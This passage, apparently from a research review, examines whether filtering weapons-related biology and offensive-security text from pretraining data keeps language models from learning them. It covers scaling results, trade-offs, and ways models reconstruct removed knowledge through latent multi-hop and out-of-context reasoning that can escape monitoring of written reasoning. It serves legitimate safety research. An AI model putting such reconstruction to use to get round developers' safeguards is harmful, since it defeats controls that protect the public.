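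The slowdown can grow even when the gap in loss stays constant, because each further improvement in loss takes more compute than the last. Filtering can therefore get stronger with scale when measured by slowdown but not when measured by loss. *DETER* also found more damage to biology than Rathi and Radford's exam results suggest. The loss on biology questions rose by a quarter to a third as much as the loss on medical ones.

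The largest filtered model in these later studies has 7 billion parameters. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, removed all but 3% of the text about the programming language Rust. They compared the filtered and unfiltered models at the same level of general progress, measured by how well each predicted other text. The filtered model predicted Rust-specific terms correctly 52% of the time, compared with 76% for the unfiltered one.

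They also asked both models to write 212 Rust functions. 18% of the filtered model's attempts compiled, meaning that they were valid programs, compared with 45% of the unfiltered model's. This is one of the few tests in which a filtered model had to carry out a task instead of recalling a fact, though a program can compile and still do the wrong thing.

### Why the gap widens, and what limits it

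The slowdown grows with compute because filtered models improve more slowly on the removed subject. If unfiltered loss falls as C^(−α), where C is compute, and filtered loss falls as C^(−β) with β smaller than α, the slowdown grows in proportion to C^(1 − β/α). Suppose that, in the earlier example, a tenfold increase in compute lowers the filtered model's medical loss by 8% instead of 10%. Its slowdown would then rise from 100 at 1,000 units of compute to about 160 at 10,000. Rathi and Radford found a smaller exponent for filtered models on medical text.

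Roland and colleagues suggest a reason for the slower improvement. A small model has so much to learn about grammar, common words and how documents are structured that almost any text will help it predict a virology paper. A larger model has already learned these things, and what remains is increasingly specific to virology, which it can't learn from cookery pages. The filtered model therefore runs out of useful material, while the unfiltered one keeps improving.

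Marosi and Antal tested a similar idea more precisely with models that learn chess from game records. They studied one skill, getting the king out of check. They left the games intact but had the training program ignore some or all of the replies to check, much like loss masking. Removing whole games that contained a check had a similar, slightly weaker effect.

They found that they could predict a model's ability from two numbers. One is *f*, the share of the skill's own examples that remain. The other is *τ*, which measures how much the rest of the data teaches about the skill compared with those examples. Relative to a model that kept all the examples, the odds that the model prefers a legal reply to one that leaves the king in danger are:

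(*f* + *τ*) / (1 + *τ*)

As the models improved overall, *τ* fell from about 0.155 to 0.0145. Early models learned a fair amount about escaping check from other positions, but later models gained much less from those positions beyond what they could learn from the examples themselves. Putting these values into the formula shows how this drop affects filters of different quality.

| Share of examples left in the data | Odds early in training, relative to the full-data model | Odds later in training, relative to the full-data model |
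|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 22% | 11% |
| 30% | 39% | 31% |

With a perfect filter, the gap widens almost tenfold. With a filter that misses 10% of the examples, it only doubles, and it can't widen much further because the relative odds never fall below *f*. Filtering therefore becomes much more effective at larger scales only if the filter misses very little. Roland and colleagues' results fit this. When they left half of the material on the filtered subjects in the training data of an 800-million-parameter model, its compute ratio on those subjects was 0.85, so the filter achieved little.

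The formula worked well for chess and for a 7-billion-parameter model's knowledge of capital cities, but it is not a general law of filtering. For several other skills, it was far off until Marosi and Antal adjusted it to the data, though *τ* fell with progress in all of them. They also found that model size mattered little among models at the same level of general progress. Larger models show a wider gap mainly because they get further in their training. That progress also makes a missing skill easier to add later, so a filtered model that is further behind can still catch up faster.

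### How far the results carry

The results are good evidence that filtering can keep a model of up to about 7 billion parameters from learning much of a subject, with little loss of its other abilities. They are much weaker evidence about the strongest models. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists WMDP biology scores of 78% to 86% for four open-weight models. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 53%, and their whole pretraining budget was $476,000. A filter that takes a model from 53% to 40% might take a stronger one from 86% to 40%, or only to 75%, and these experiments don't show which.

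*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. Developers of large models could help answer it, since some already filter their data. But the documents they publish about their models often leave out how much data they removed, which makes results hard to compare.

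The tests also challenge filtering less than real use would. The exam questions and prediction loss gave the models no chance to work out by reasoning what they couldn't recall, and O'Brien and colleagues' models lacked the post-training that turns a model into a chatbot. Marosi and Antal's programming test is closer to real use, but writing a short function is still very different from planning a laboratory project.

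Finally, the subjects removed in these experiments are stand-ins for the real hazards and may be easier to remove. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. A small subject is not necessarily a problem, since Rust made up only 0.22% of Marosi and Antal's corpus. But Rust has a distinctive syntax that a program can search for, and Roland and colleagues' subjects came in separate collections that they could leave out. Knowledge about weapons is harder to separate from ordinary science, so removing as large a share of it would mean losing more ordinary science too.

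## How much would have to be removed, and what would be left

How much ordinary science a filter must remove depends on the standard of removal the developer wants to meet. The narrowest filter would remove only explicit instructions for causing harm. Wider filters would also remove the specialist papers behind those instructions, then the field's textbooks, then general science and code, and finally the text from which a model learns to reason. The table lists these filters for biology and programming, from narrowest to widest, and each row includes everything in the rows above it. Researchers have tested only the narrower filters, so the lower rows are based on argument.

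| What the filter removes | Useful ability lost in biology | Useful ability lost in programming | Highest standard it could meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instructions | Almost none | Some testing of a system's defences | None reliably, because research papers contain much of the same information |
| Specialist papers | Research on vaccines, gene therapy and outbreaks | Finding and fixing security flaws | The weakest: no document states the information |
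| Textbooks of the field | Much of medicine and microbiology | Work on operating systems, browsers and networks | Part of the next: no short combination of documents implies it |
| General science and code | All of biology and chemistry | All programming | The strict standard for most of biology, but not for programming |
| Text that teaches reasoning | Nearly everything | Nearly everything | The strict standard for both |

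### Instructions and specialist papers

Removing explicit instructions would be the smallest loss, because few people have a legitimate use for them. In biology, though, the remaining documents could still state the dangerous information. Research papers have methods sections so that other laboratories can repeat the work. If the work made a virus spread more easily between mammals, the methods section explains how to do that, whatever the researchers intended.

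A filter therefore has to remove specialist papers, as O'Brien and colleagues tried to do. The topics they wanted their model not to learn include dual-use virology, viral vectors, pathogens modified to be more dangerous, and reverse genetics, which means building a virus from its genetic sequence. Vaccine developers also use reverse genetics, so a model trained without these papers is less useful to them. A filter that caught every such paper would meet the weakest standard, but it would leave in the textbooks that explain how viruses replicate and the manuals that explain how to edit genes.

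*On excluding dangerous information from training*, an online essay, lists programming material that would have to be removed, including records of known vulnerabilities, techniques for exploiting them, the protections that attackers have to get around, and security tools. It also lists some debatable items, such as the source code for the part of Linux that handles network traffic. The essay argues that most users never need this material, and that it is self-contained enough to remove without much harm to the model's other abilities.

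One reader objected that a model with no knowledge of security would write insecure code. The model might warn its users, but people in a hurry would ignore the warning, and criminals would take over their websites. The essay's author replied that safe programming mostly requires knowing common mistakes and how to avoid them, and that this knowledge could stay in the data. Compilers and operating systems apply many of the other protections automatically, so ordinary programmers never deal with them. The reader accepted this answer.

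It is a good answer to the worry about insecure code, but it limits what the filter can achieve, because attackers can learn what to look for from pages that teach programmers to avoid common mistakes. The essay also assumes that models learn little from a few examples and are far from inventing attacks themselves. Those assumptions are much less safe now than when its author wrote it. O'Brien (2026), lead author of the biology study, wants to test whether a filter can remove offensive security knowledge without harming other software engineering ability. O'Brien expects that this may be difficult, but had expected the same of biology.

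### Textbooks, general science and code

The next standard requires that no set of remaining documents implies the dangerous information, so textbooks would also have to be removed. A reader who knows how viruses enter cells and how laboratories alter genes can work out much of what the missing papers were about. The equivalent programming books explain how an operating system manages memory and how computers communicate over a network, and most attack techniques are unintended uses of these mechanisms.

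O'Brien and colleagues wanted their models to keep most harmless biology, and they tested for this with high-school and college biology exam questions. They left out questions on virology and medical genetics because these overlapped too much with the material they were trying to remove. Even a filter aimed at specialist papers therefore affects some textbook subjects.

Rathi and Radford have come closest to removing a whole field, in their work on medicine. As intended, their models lost the ability to answer both everyday health questions and exam questions. But a company that removed virology and microbiology textbooks would be selling a model that could not help a nurse treat an infection.

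A field's methods can also be learned outside its textbooks. A paper on a harmless soil bacterium may describe the same laboratory techniques as one on a dangerous pathogen. A commenter on O'Brien's page similarly argued that a model that had never read about bombs might still be able to design a compact device that releases a lot of energy in under a second. The commenter saw only two ways to prevent this: removing all of physics and chemistry, or weakening the model's ability to solve problems.

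Removing all general science and code would affect biology and programming differently. Biology consists largely of observations. Evolution determined which proteins let a particular virus into human cells, and nobody could work that out from physics without experiments or other people's results. A model trained on no biology or chemistry would have to discover such facts itself, which is what the strict standard requires.

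Removing all biology from the training data would mean filtering many kinds of text, because biology turns up in farming advice, cookery, hospital dramas and histories of the plague. Even a very thorough filter would probably leave basic facts, such as that some diseases spread through the air, while removing the details needed to make a weapon.

People designed computers, by contrast, and much of how they work follows from a few rules. A capable mathematician who had never seen a program could learn a programming language from its manual and then work out that writing past the end of a program's allotted memory will overwrite something else. Removing all code would make this much harder for a model but would not meet the strict standard.

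It would also be very expensive. The reader who worried about insecure code suggested training on no code at all, since a model that plainly can't program does less damage than one that programs badly. But another commenter on O'Brien's page pointed out that programming ability is one of the main commercial reasons for building these models. Training on code may also help with other tasks. *To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi, Su et al., 2024) found that adding code to the training data improved scores on reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2%.

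### Text that teaches reasoning

To meet the strict standard for programming, a developer would also have to remove mathematics, logic and anything else that shows how to work through a problem. Court judgments teach a model to weigh evidence, detective novels teach it to rule out suspects, and cookery books that explain why dough rises teach it to connect causes with effects.

Such a filter would meet the standard by producing a model that can't reason, even if the data still contained the facts it needed. It would protect against every kind of misuse that requires reasoning, but it would also make the model nearly useless for legitimate work.

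Applying the strict standard to programming would therefore rule out a useful general-purpose model. Such a model may still be possible if the standard is applied to biology, though it would know no biology.

### What share of the data filters have removed

The filters that researchers have tested removed between a few percent and half of the training data. The University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* reports that the filter in the O'Brien study removed around 8–9%, but doesn't specify the training phase. The O'Brien study gives a figure for each phase, and the last column below averages them, weighted by the length of each phase.

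| Model | First 500 billion tokens | Final 50 billion tokens | Whole of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong filter | 8.42% | 9.36% | about 8.5% |
| Weak filter | 8.42% | 4.96% | about 8.1% |

These are shares of documents. The share of tokens may well be higher, because longer documents are more likely to contain two terms from the blocklist. In the final phase, the classifier approved nearly half of the documents that the blocklist had flagged. Only the blocklist was used on the first 500 billion tokens, so much of what it removed there was probably harmless too. The university is therefore too generous when it describes the removed text as only the relevant material.

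Chen and colleagues don't report what share of the data their filter removed. Rathi and Radford set their token and document classifiers to remove different shares, from 3% to 50% of all tokens. They trained a 521-million-parameter model at each setting and measured how well it predicted medical and biological research papers.

Removing more text made the models worse at medicine, but it also made them worse at biology, which they were supposed to keep.

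### Losing tokens and losing subjects

Losing half the training data sounds disastrous, but most of the harm depends on which half it is. A rough way to see this is to calculate what would happen if a developer deleted text at random. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and fitted a formula to their loss. It is often called the Chinchilla formula, after the largest model in the study:

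L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. With 15 trillion tokens, the third term is about 0.084. Deleting half the tokens multiplies this term by 2^0.28, or 1.21, so the loss rises by about 0.018.

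In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues later found that the published numbers did not fit the original data well. Their new estimates suggest that losing data matters even less.

| Share deleted at random | Tokens left | Rise in loss, 2022 formula | Rise in loss, corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.5 trillion | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| 50% | 7.5 trillion | 0.018 | 0.009 |
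| 90% | 1.5 trillion | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 99% | 150 billion | 0.22 | 0.14 |

By the 2022 formula, a model with 70 billion parameters would have to be about twice as large to make up for losing half its data, and more than a thousand times larger to make up for losing 90%. No increase in size could make up for losing 99%, because the rise in loss is greater than the whole of the formula's second term. These figures are only illustrative, because the original models trained on at most about 500 billion tokens, far fewer than the 15 trillion assumed here.

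The formula also treats all tokens as interchangeable, which is reasonable for random deletion but not for filtering. Suppose 0.1% of the 15 trillion tokens, or 15 billion, are about virology. Deleting 99% of the data at random would leave 150 million tokens of virology, about as much text as all 24,453 papers in the WMDP forget set. The model would be worse at everything, but it could still learn a good deal of virology. A perfect filter could remove the whole subject by deleting 0.1% of the data, with almost no effect on the average loss.

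The effect of removing training data depends on which data is removed as well as how much. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024), about 17% of the mix was code and 25% was mathematics and reasoning, or 42% in total. Deleting 42% of the tokens at random would raise the loss by about 0.014. Deleting those two categories would remove the same number of tokens, but the model would learn very little programming or mathematics.

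Neither a small change in average loss nor a small share of removed text shows that a filter has done little damage, because the damage depends on which subjects disappear from the training data. Filters that define harmful content narrowly remove few tokens, and a developer could easily do without 10% of the data.

### Replacing the missing text

Developers can replace removed text fairly easily unless they already use most of what is available. In *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated that the usable stock of public text written by people is around 300 trillion tokens, though the true figure could be three times smaller or larger. A developer who trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore has plenty of other text to choose from. They expected developers to use the whole stock at some point between 2026 and 2032.

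A developer can also train on the remaining text more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that up to four passes over the same data worked almost as well as the same amount of new text. Further repetition helped less and less. By that measure, a developer could delete up to three quarters of a corpus and train on the rest four times with little loss of general ability. After deleting 90%, the developer would need ten passes to reach the original number of tokens, and the later passes would help noticeably less.

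Neither method restores a subject missing from the training data. More cookery pages won't teach a model immunology, and training on the remaining biology four times won't supply what was in the papers the filter removed. Replacement works best at the edges of the forget domain, where harmless text on neighbouring topics exists and the filter has removed too much of it.

A developer could also have a language model write new text to replace the general biology that was removed, without the dangerous parts. But a model able to explain biology may include something the filter was meant to remove, so synthetic documents need the same screening as real ones.

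O'Brien and colleagues ran into a related difficulty when they tried to teach their models false information about biological threats. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, rewrite the forget papers in two ways. One version contained errors a non-expert wouldn't notice, while the other departed radically from the original and kept bringing in high-school cell biology. Adding these documents in the final phase of pretraining gave no clear benefit over filtering alone.

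Fine-tuning filtered models on the false documents often raised their scores on the biological threat questions. Incorrect text shouldn't teach correct facts, so the researchers suspect the documents made the models familiar enough with biological concepts to exploit shortcuts in the test. If so, the models had not become more dangerous. But a developer who replaced dangerous papers with harmless imitations could get similarly misleading scores, which would make it hard to tell whether the filter had worked.

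### Why Anthropic decided against relying on filtering

Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had considered filtering information about chemical and biological weapons out of training data and judged it a poor fit. A central concern was that filtering would remove whole subjects. Wei acknowledged that jailbreaks and the theft of a model's parameters would matter much less if the model knew little about a dangerous subject.

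Anthropic found, however, that removing only information directly about these weapons had a relatively small effect on what its models could do. Broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei thought further research might improve them, but that success would probably require removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry. This would make the models much less useful to scientists, and it was not clear that the reduction in risk would be worth it.

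Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research with tools instead of answering from memory. Anthropic had also tried filtering out data that teaches this kind of research, but did not consider the result safe enough. It chose to rely on Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screen prompts and answers, partly because it can update them when someone finds a new jailbreak. Wei did not rule out filtering for subjects with few legitimate uses, such as research on how to control AI systems that might misbehave.

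Wei gave no figures, which makes the account hard to check. Despite an apparent conflict, it can be reconciled with the encouraging results that Chen and colleagues published from the same company. Their 33% reduction is a drop of 2.9 percentage points on a multiple-choice test, which someone deciding whether a model is safe to release could fairly call relatively small. Chen and colleagues also found that when they filtered too aggressively, chemistry and biology were the first harmless subjects in which performance declined, which supports Wei's concern about side effects.

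### The reported attempt with Claude Opus 4

In an online discussion of Wei's post, one participant said Anthropic had already tried this on a released model, Claude Opus 4. According to the participant, the company filtered some weapons-related material from the training data to keep the model below the company's threshold for stronger safeguards, but could not show that it had succeeded.

Anthropic's own documents confirm only the second part. In May 2025 the company released Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which are meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) says the company had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but could not rule it out.

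The evidence for filtering is much weaker. The system card mentions several methods for cleaning and filtering the training data, including "deduplication and classification", but not what the classification was for. Its chapter on weapons tests doesn't mention removing weapons material. O'Brien and colleagues do cite the system card among several company documents that mention filtering harmful content, but they note that none gives details. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes measures that protect the released model, such as classifiers, monitoring and rewards for reporting jailbreaks, but data filtering is not among them. The attempt may have happened, but these documents don't establish that it did.

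The test results are loosely consistent with a model that has some gaps in its knowledge. Opus 4 outperformed experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, while an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did so on 18. Over the same period, performance on long virology tasks improved substantially. But Anthropic considers the scoring of the 33 questions unreliable, and a difference of one question is too small to be meaningful.

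Another trial came closer to measuring practical help. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Every plan contained critical errors. Anthropic had judged that an increase of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, but it considered this result too close to that limit to be reassuring.

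It would have been hard to change the results of these tests by filtering training data, because the participants could use Claude's research tools and Anthropic also gave the model search tools for its knowledge tests. A model that had never seen a particular paper might still have been able to look it up. A filter could therefore greatly lower a model's WMDP score but barely change the results that led to Anthropic's decision.

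### Replacement data, better tests and separate models

O'Brien replied to Wei that the public needed more evidence before deciding for or against filtering. O'Brien asked whether Anthropic had run the relevant experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones, and whether it had used a plain blocklist or a filter with several stages. O'Brien also asked how much related harmless knowledge the models had lost, and whether the company had tried to restore it with further training on safe text.

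O'Brien emphasised replacement data. In the biology study, replacing the flagged documents with extra general biology had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. This is a good answer to the worry that a filter will damage a model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects. It does less to address Wei's main concern, because researchers in the dual-use subjects themselves would lose the most, and general biology can't replace the papers they need.

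The choice of test matters for a similar reason. O'Brien asked whether Anthropic had used textbook-style questions, such as those in WMDP, or practical tasks designed by experts. The biology study relied on textbook-style questions. If Anthropic judged its filters by tasks like those in the system card, both sides could be right about their own results. The practical tasks are the better guide for deciding whether to release a model.

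O'Brien's most constructive suggestion was to train two models. A developer would pretrain one model on filtered data, then train a copy of it further on the text the filter had removed. Nearly everyone would use the filtered model, while registered specialists, such as biologists, would have access to the other. Rathi and Radford suggest this could be efficient. In their experiments, filtering had most of its effect early in training, so a developer should be able to add the missing knowledge later without starting again.

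Developers can also treat specialists differently in simpler ways. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users of a filtered model access to a database of dual-use information. Anthropic already exempts some vetted organisations from certain classifier blocks, which gives them access to more of the model's knowledge without a second model. All of these arrangements require the developer to control the parameters, so none helps with open-weight models.

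Having two models would make the removal less of a problem for scientists, but the developer would still have to decide how much biology the public model should cover. O'Brien suggested that material up to the first year of a doctorate might be enough for most people. But Anthropic's threshold concerns attackers with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. A model at O'Brien's level would cover more biology than these attackers know, and might still be able to help them with much of the work. Lowering the level would make the model safer, but students and doctors would start to notice the gaps.

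O'Brien has since become more pessimistic. Writing in autumn 2026, O'Brien worried that the biology study had been too optimistic, and argued that aggressive filtering may work for a while but will fail as models become more capable. If so, a developer would have to keep removing more data to get the same protection.

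## How a model can rebuild removed knowledge from what remains

Filtering may work less well on more capable models, partly because they can infer more from the hints left in the remaining documents. Some of this inference can happen through out-of-context reasoning, which *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) defines as reaching a conclusion that takes real reasoning when none of that reasoning appears in the prompt or in anything the model writes. Some of the reasoning may happen while the model produces its answer, and some may happen during training, if the easiest way to predict many scattered facts is to learn what they have in common.

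### Working out a city from distances

The best-known demonstration is *Connecting the Dots*, in which Treutlein, Choi and colleagues gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos code names such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 examples per city. Each example gave a distance or compass direction, usually between a coded city and a known one at least 2,000 kilometres away. The researchers added errors of up to 200 kilometres to the distances.

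When asked which city a code stood for, GPT-3.5 was right 56% of the time, with no distances in the prompt and no chance to reason in writing. A model that knew the five cities but not which code belonged to which would be right 20% of the time. GPT-3.5 could also use what it had inferred. It was asked to pick a common food in the coded city from five options, with the wrong ones taken from neighbouring countries. It gave the right dish a probability of 57%.

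The same study included four other tasks.

| Task | What each training document showed | What the model had to do | How GPT-3.5 did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | One toss of a coin | Say whether a biased coin favours one side 70% or 80% of the time | Tended to answer 80% whichever coin it had seen |
| Functions | One input and output of a coded rule, such as x + 14 | Write the rule as code | Right for most simple rules, worse on complex ones |
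| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed rules | Pick out both rules from a list of five | Poor, but better than guessing |
| Parity | Whether the sum of several hidden 0s and 1s is odd or even | Give each hidden value | 80% probability on the right value, against 50% for guessing |

The coin task shows how much evidence a model can combine during training. Telling a 70% coin from an 80% coin with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses, and each toss was in a separate document. The models trained on the 80% coin favoured the answer "80%" more strongly than the others did. The researchers could tell which coin a model had seen from those differences alone in 22 of 24 cases. The models had picked up the information but were bad at reporting it, so a model that answers a direct question wrongly may still have inferred something from its training data.

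The city result probably occurred because GPT-3.5 already had a detailed concept of Paris, so fine-tuning only had to link the code name to it. Hints about a removed subject may be harder to use if the filter has also removed the concept they point to. But a model can also build a concept from familiar parts. GPT-3.5 learned rules such as x + 883, which it had probably rarely seen before, because it could already add.

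The conditions also favoured the model. The fine-tuning data contained thousands of documents in a uniform format, all about the same few hidden facts, while hints in a real corpus are rarer and mixed with irrelevant text. The researchers chose famous cities because the model had trouble with less famous ones. If the hidden city was Ankara, it would say Istanbul, even when the examples included distances to nearby Turkish cities. Obscure technical details would probably be hard to infer for the same reason. In 2024 the researchers thought models were unlikely to piece together anything dangerous this way.

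### Evidence from stronger models

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave both models. On three of them, it was no better at predicting new examples like those in the training data, so the gain seems to have come from inference. However, the two models may differ in more than size.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports a similar difference. In its experiments, models learned facts about fictional chatbots, then had to identify which chatbot had produced a sample text. GPT-4o could do this for some of the chatbots' behaviours, but the smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of it.

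Other experiments found that models draw broad conclusions from narrow training. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reports that Betley and colleagues trained a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds, and that it then began to behave as if it were living in that century. Evans describes a model that learned to make risky financial choices from examples that never mentioned risk, and afterwards called itself "risk-loving".

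These results weaken the assumption that a model learns only what its training documents state. But they all come from fine-tuning on data that researchers wrote for the experiments. None of the experiments removed a subject from the pretraining data and then tested whether the model had reconstructed it from the rest.

### Joining two facts without writing anything down

To rebuild a removed fact, a model often has to combine two others. Balesni, Korbak and Evans tested this in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) by fine-tuning four models, including GPT-4o, on pairs of facts about invented people, such as "Russ's spouse is Hay" and "Hay's birthplace is Showing". They then asked the models for the birthplace of Russ's spouse. The models recalled each fact perfectly, but did no better than chance at combining them when they had to answer immediately. They usually answered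 correctly when they could write out the steps.

The researchers suggest that the difficulty comes from the name that links the two facts. The model learns from the first fact to produce "Hay" as an answer, but it needs "Hay" as input to use the second. Once the model has written the name down, it can read it and retrieve the birthplace.

The models did better when both facts had appeared in the same training document. This suggests that developers should screen review articles and textbooks especially carefully, because they bring related findings together. Removing these texts might make inference harder even if the individual findings remain in separate papers.

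They also did better when one of the facts came from pretraining. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, and then asked who created that language without naming it. The model answered about 20% of such questions correctly. It knew the real-world fact needed for about 65% of them, so it made the connection in roughly a third of the cases where it could have.

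More recent models do much better when both facts come from pretraining. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2025) tested models on questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and the element with atomic number 86 is radon. The models had to answer immediately. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

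| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance with four facts. For the two newer models, the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. The numbers contain no information, but they give the model more tokens to process before answering, and adding them raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on three facts from 18% to 34%. Gemini's figures are the least certain, because Google doesn't let users turn off the model's reasoning and Greenblatt had to use a workaround.

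The improvement is uneven, since Opus 4 beat its successor, Opus 4.5. But Gemini 3 Pro did far better than GPT-4, and stronger models have appeared since.

A model can also seem to join two facts when it has only seen a question's subject and its answer together in training. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of a question asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Her name often appears near "United States", so a model could answer correctly without knowing the year. They excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. Tests of filtered models need to exclude such questions too.

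### Facts learned in one direction, and what writing changes

Models also have trouble reversing what they have learned. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Evans calls this a fundamental limitation of out-of-context reasoning. The limitation applies mainly to arbitrary facts such as names. In *Connecting the Dots*, GPT-3.5 could work out the coded rules' inputs from their outputs, probably because it knew how to undo arithmetic.

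This could make filtering more effective than one would expect from the text that remains. Suppose a filter removes every guide to choosing plants for dry, shady walls but leaves an encyclopedia that lists the needs of each plant. A model that has to answer immediately may not be able to work backward from a gardener's dry, shady wall to a plant that suits it.

If the model can reason in writing, it can list plants, recall what each one needs and cross off those that won't grow there. The list still has to include the right plant, but the model no longer needs to have learned the fact in reverse. Writing also makes joining two facts much easier, as the invented couples showed.

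Rathi and Radford argue that an advanced model that lacks the removed knowledge will have to work it out through long written reasoning, which gives a developer's monitoring program much more text to examine than a short answer would. Such monitoring only works if the developer runs the model, so it does little for open-weight models. It also becomes less useful as models learn to do more steps without writing them down.

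### Combining concepts that never appeared together

A model can also produce something new by combining familiar concepts. In 2023, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues studied this in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, using image generators trained on simple pictures of coloured shapes. They left some combinations of shape, colour and size out of the training data. For example, the data might include large red triangles, large blue circles and small red circles, but no small blue triangles.

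The models learned to draw the missing combinations, but the ability appeared late and rather suddenly. According to the researchers, this is because every part of a new combination has to be right, so the chances of getting each part right are multiplied together. If a model gets shape, colour and size right half the time each, it will draw the correct picture about 13% of the time. If it gets each one right 90% of the time, that rises to 73%.

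A filter that makes one necessary concept rare in the training data can hold back every combination that includes it. But a model that has almost mastered the individual concepts may look harmless and then improve quickly. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024), Park, Okawa and colleagues found that image models could make some new combinations before ordinary prompts could elicit them. The researchers could detect this ability only by adjusting the models' internal representations.

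Language models apply what they know about one thing to similar things, much as people do. Someone who learns a new fact about robins is more likely to expect it to be true of sparrows than of whales. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) tested whether models generalise this way. They invented eight things with nonsense names, arranged them in a family tree, and continued pretraining existing models on data that included sentences about them. No sentence stated which things were related, but close relatives shared more properties.

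The researchers then taught the models a new property of only one item. The models came to expect that item's nearest relative to have the property, more than they expected it to have properties taught for items in other branches. This difference disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from the training data. After filtering, a model that has read nothing about how one bird nests might similarly make a good guess from what it has read about the bird's relatives. This experiment is closer to the real case than the city task because it used ordinary pretraining text, although the invented sentences still made up 2–4% of the tokens.

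### The first-principles objection

The commenter on O'Brien's page thought a model might design a bomb without having read about one. More generally, the objection is that a capable model can rebuild removed knowledge from first principles. It rests on the claim that the model would do this with the same reasoning it uses to help an engineer find a fault or a student finish a proof, so a developer can't remove the ability to rebuild harmful knowledge without also losing those useful abilities.

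Suppose a developer deletes everything about croissants from a model's training data. The remaining data still includes the facts that butter contains water, that water turns to steam in an oven, and that kneading makes dough elastic. If someone asks for a crisp pastry with many thin layers, the model could infer that sheets of solid butter would keep layers of dough apart and that steam would then lift them. It might arrive at the basic method without having seen the word "croissant".

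The remaining text would probably help the model, because it contains traces of what the filter removed. For example, a character in a novel brushes flakes of pastry off a coat, and a baker complains that butter leaks out in a warm kitchen. The same commenter made this point about bombs, which appear in fiction and news reports. With these traces, reconstruction is more like solving a puzzle with a few pieces missing than inventing something. In 2025, the commenter allowed that language models might never be able to do this, since they had been poor at innovation so far, but that is much less reassuring now.

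The objection shows that filtering cannot guarantee that a model lacks the removed knowledge if it reasons well enough, but not how well the model would have to reason or how reliable its answer would be.

### Effort, errors and practical knowledge

A model that has to derive a recipe may need many attempts and a lot of computing, while one that remembers it can write it out in seconds. If the model runs on a company's servers, this delay gives the company time to notice someone repeatedly asking for the same thing in different ways. The delay will offer less protection as computing gets cheaper, and the owner of an open-weight model can let it run for as long as they like.

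Models can also make mistakes when they reconstruct removed knowledge. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, tested five language models and concluded that the same mechanism produces both correct and false inferences. Models link concepts that occur together, even when they are unrelated. If everyone from Lyon in the training data happens to play chess, a model may infer that a new person from Lyon plays chess as readily as it infers that they speak French.

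In a long derivation, such errors add up. If each step is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, a chain of 20 steps will be fully correct only 36% of the time. A model can reduce these errors by checking its work, which is easiest when it can get feedback, for example by running a program. In the croissant derivation, the model gets no feedback on whether the dough has risen.

Even a correct derivation can leave out practical knowledge. General principles don't specify how many times to fold the dough, how long to chill it, or how firm the butter should feel. Bakers learned those things through trial and error. A model could suggest sensible values, but someone would have to test them. This is the most durable of the replies, though the need for testing gives far more protection in laboratory work than in programming, where a model can run its own tests.

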